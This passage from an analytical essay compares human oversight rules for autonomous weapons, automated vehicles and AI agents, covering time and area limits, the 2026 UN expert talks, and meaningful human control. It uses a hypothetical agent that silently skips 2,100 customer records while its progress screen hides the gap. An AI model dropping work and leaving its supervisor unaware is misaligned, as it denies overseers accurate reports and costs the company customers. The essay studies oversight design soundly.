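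None of these duties applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Why a commander's knowledge goes out of date

The commander who activates an autonomous weapon may be the last person to make a decision. Suppose a commander sends one to search a valley for armored vehicles at 2 p.m., after an hour of surveillance has shown no civilians there. The laws of war require attackers to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage, and the commander has done so for the valley as it was at 2 p.m. If a bus full of evacuees stops beside a tank at 5 p.m., nobody has weighed the harm to them against the advantage of destroying the tank.

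A simple model shows why both time and area matter. If groups of civilians enter each square kilometer at a steady rate *r* per hour, and the weapon searches *A* square kilometers for *t* hours, then:

chance that at least one group arrives = 1 − *e*^(−*r* · *A* · *t*)

Suppose one group of civilians enters each square kilometer every 20 hours on average, so *r* is 0.05. If the weapon searches four square kilometers for half an hour, the chance that at least one group enters during the search is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 10 percent. Over twelve hours it is about 91 percent. To run for twelve hours at the original risk, the weapon would have to stay within a sixth of a square kilometer. Civilians do not arrive at a steady rate, and an evacuation could fill the valley in minutes, but the commander's knowledge of who is there still becomes less reliable as the time and the area grow.

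A commander's knowledge of the target area goes out of date while an autonomous weapon operates, which is a reason to limit how long and how widely the weapon may operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended limits on duration, area and scale since 2021, partly so that people can apply their judgment to a specific attack. In August 2026, it also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Under the second restriction, the commander's knowledge would go out of date more slowly, because a tank remains a military object, whereas a school that soldiers were using as a barracks may be only a school again once they leave. The restriction would not protect evacuees who are near a tank.

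A United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) took up the same idea in a shared draft under a treaty on conventional weapons. The December 2025 version, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that countries should make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon could make on its own. The draft contained no figures, so those responsible would have to work out how long their knowledge stays valid.

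### What the 2026 talks produced

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the report's definition, which covers weapons and other technology "operating together." Earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, one sensor might spot a target, another confirm it and a third unit attack, with roles changing to fit the situation. A commander who has to judge the weapon in advance may therefore not know which combination will carry out the attack.

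According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Explainability and traceability matter most to a supervisor who returns after an attack, because they concern whether anyone can reconstruct what the weapon did and why. Three days before the report was adopted, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged countries to keep the draft's restrictions on time and space. Human Rights Watch's account of the final report does not list these restrictions among the losses, which suggests that they survived in some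 form.

The agreed elements are not binding. At a conference in November, countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a phrase about "prohibitions and restrictions," and that both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m. A limit on duration is a restriction, so the conference left open whether a future agreement will contain one.

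### Judgment before launch

Some governments think that a person can exercise enough judgment before the weapon is launched. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The United States says that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that no single level of judgment suits every situation. The phrase does not require anyone to watch the weapon or be able to call it back.

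The directive does require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. These limits resemble those in the United Nations draft, but the commander's intentions set the time frame, so a twelve-hour search is allowed if the commander intends one.

Türkiye took a similar position on the day the experts adopted their report. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia went further at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate accepted that human control matters but wanted each country to choose its form, and saw no convincing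 case for new restrictions.

The practical argument for this view is that constant contact is sometimes impossible. Submerged vehicles are out of radio contact until they surface, and an enemy can jam the link to a drone. A law requiring that a person be able to step in at every moment would rule out many weapons in these conditions, including some that attack only a warship the crew has already identified.

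That is a good objection to requiring constant contact but a poor one to limiting duration, because the commander can set a timer before launch. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines sets such a limit by prohibiting drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 2025 draft would similarly have accepted weapons that deactivate or destroy themselves instead of ones a person can switch off.

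How much a commander can judge in advance also depends on how specific the decision is. The chair of the talks distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category of targets from which the weapon selects. A commander who approves an attack on a formation has at least considered the targets that the weapon will attack, while one who approves a category cannot know what will fit it three hours later.

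However well a commander judges the situation before launch, they cannot respond to a ceasefire that begins after they lose contact with the weapon. A time limit does not solve this, but it caps how long the weapon can go on fighting. This seems to be the strongest reason to want a limit even when the commander judged everything correctly at the start.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for a system to be under human control even when nobody is steering it. As Baum and colleagues summarize them, the first, tracking, requires that the system would have acted differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people had been different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what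 it can do and to be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching, so the engineer could in principle have meaningful control over her agent while she sleeps. But the tracking condition fails for the 2,100 records the agent skipped, because its behavior there did not depend on what she wanted. It skipped them because their dates were unreadable, and it would have done the same if she had wanted to discard the old accounts.

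In later work, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain how this can happen in a system that seems obedient. They separate proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to reasons to brake or merge but not to its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The engineer's agent likewise followed her instruction to copy records but stopped taking into account her goal of keeping the company's customers.

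Tracing is easier for her to satisfy, perhaps too easy. It concerns whether the right person is responsible for the system, so if she knows in general what the agent can do and accepted responsibility for the run, she may meet the condition at 7:50 without knowing anything that happened overnight. The check-in matters more for tracking, because it is her chance to discover that the agent has not been following her reasons, though the progress screen alone would not show her this.

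### Control before and after the action

Baum and colleagues build on this account in their proposal for anticipatory oversight, in which the supervisor sets rules before the run and inspects the results afterward. They argue that an agent needs its supervisor's distal reasons in writing. A manager can draw on years of shared experience with an employee and ask whether the employee sees why a task matters, but an AI agent lacks that background, and talking to it may not change how it behaves.

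Baum and colleagues also consider the approach arguably compatible with Article 14. In their view, the running of an agent includes setting the task and inspecting the outcome, as well as the actions in between. The engineer would therefore be overseeing the agent while it is in use at 8 p.m. and again at 7:50 a.m. This view is reasonable for the abilities to understand and interpret. It is less convincing for the ability to stop the system, because stopping it at 7:50 does little about an email sent at midnight. They partly address this problem with escalation conditions, such as trip wires and uncertainty thresholds, that bring a person back during the run.

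The proposal also makes the supervisor answer for the agent's mistakes, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The engineer could not reasonably have foreseen every unreadable date, but she would still owe the missing customers an explanation. This closes a gap in responsibility, but she would be answerable for the skipped records before she knew they existed. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that such a scheme gives supervisors an illusion of control.

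### Time to catch up

Among these rules and the ones for vehicles, only UN Regulation 157 states how much time the returning person has. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop itself. That time is meant for taking over, and drivers also have to make sense of the traffic within it. Article 14 is written on the assumption that overseers will have time to use their abilities. Directive 3000.09 and the weapons draft limit how long the machine acts alone, which can leave the supervisor less to catch up on, but they don't set aside time for catching up.

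German law needs no such figure for the remote assistants of automated vehicles, because the vehicle must already have stopped safely. A rule for check-ins could likewise bar an agent from irreversible actions until its supervisor has finished reviewing its work. The hiring agent would then hold its 300 rejection letters until the recruiter had finished, whether that took ten minutes or the whole morning.
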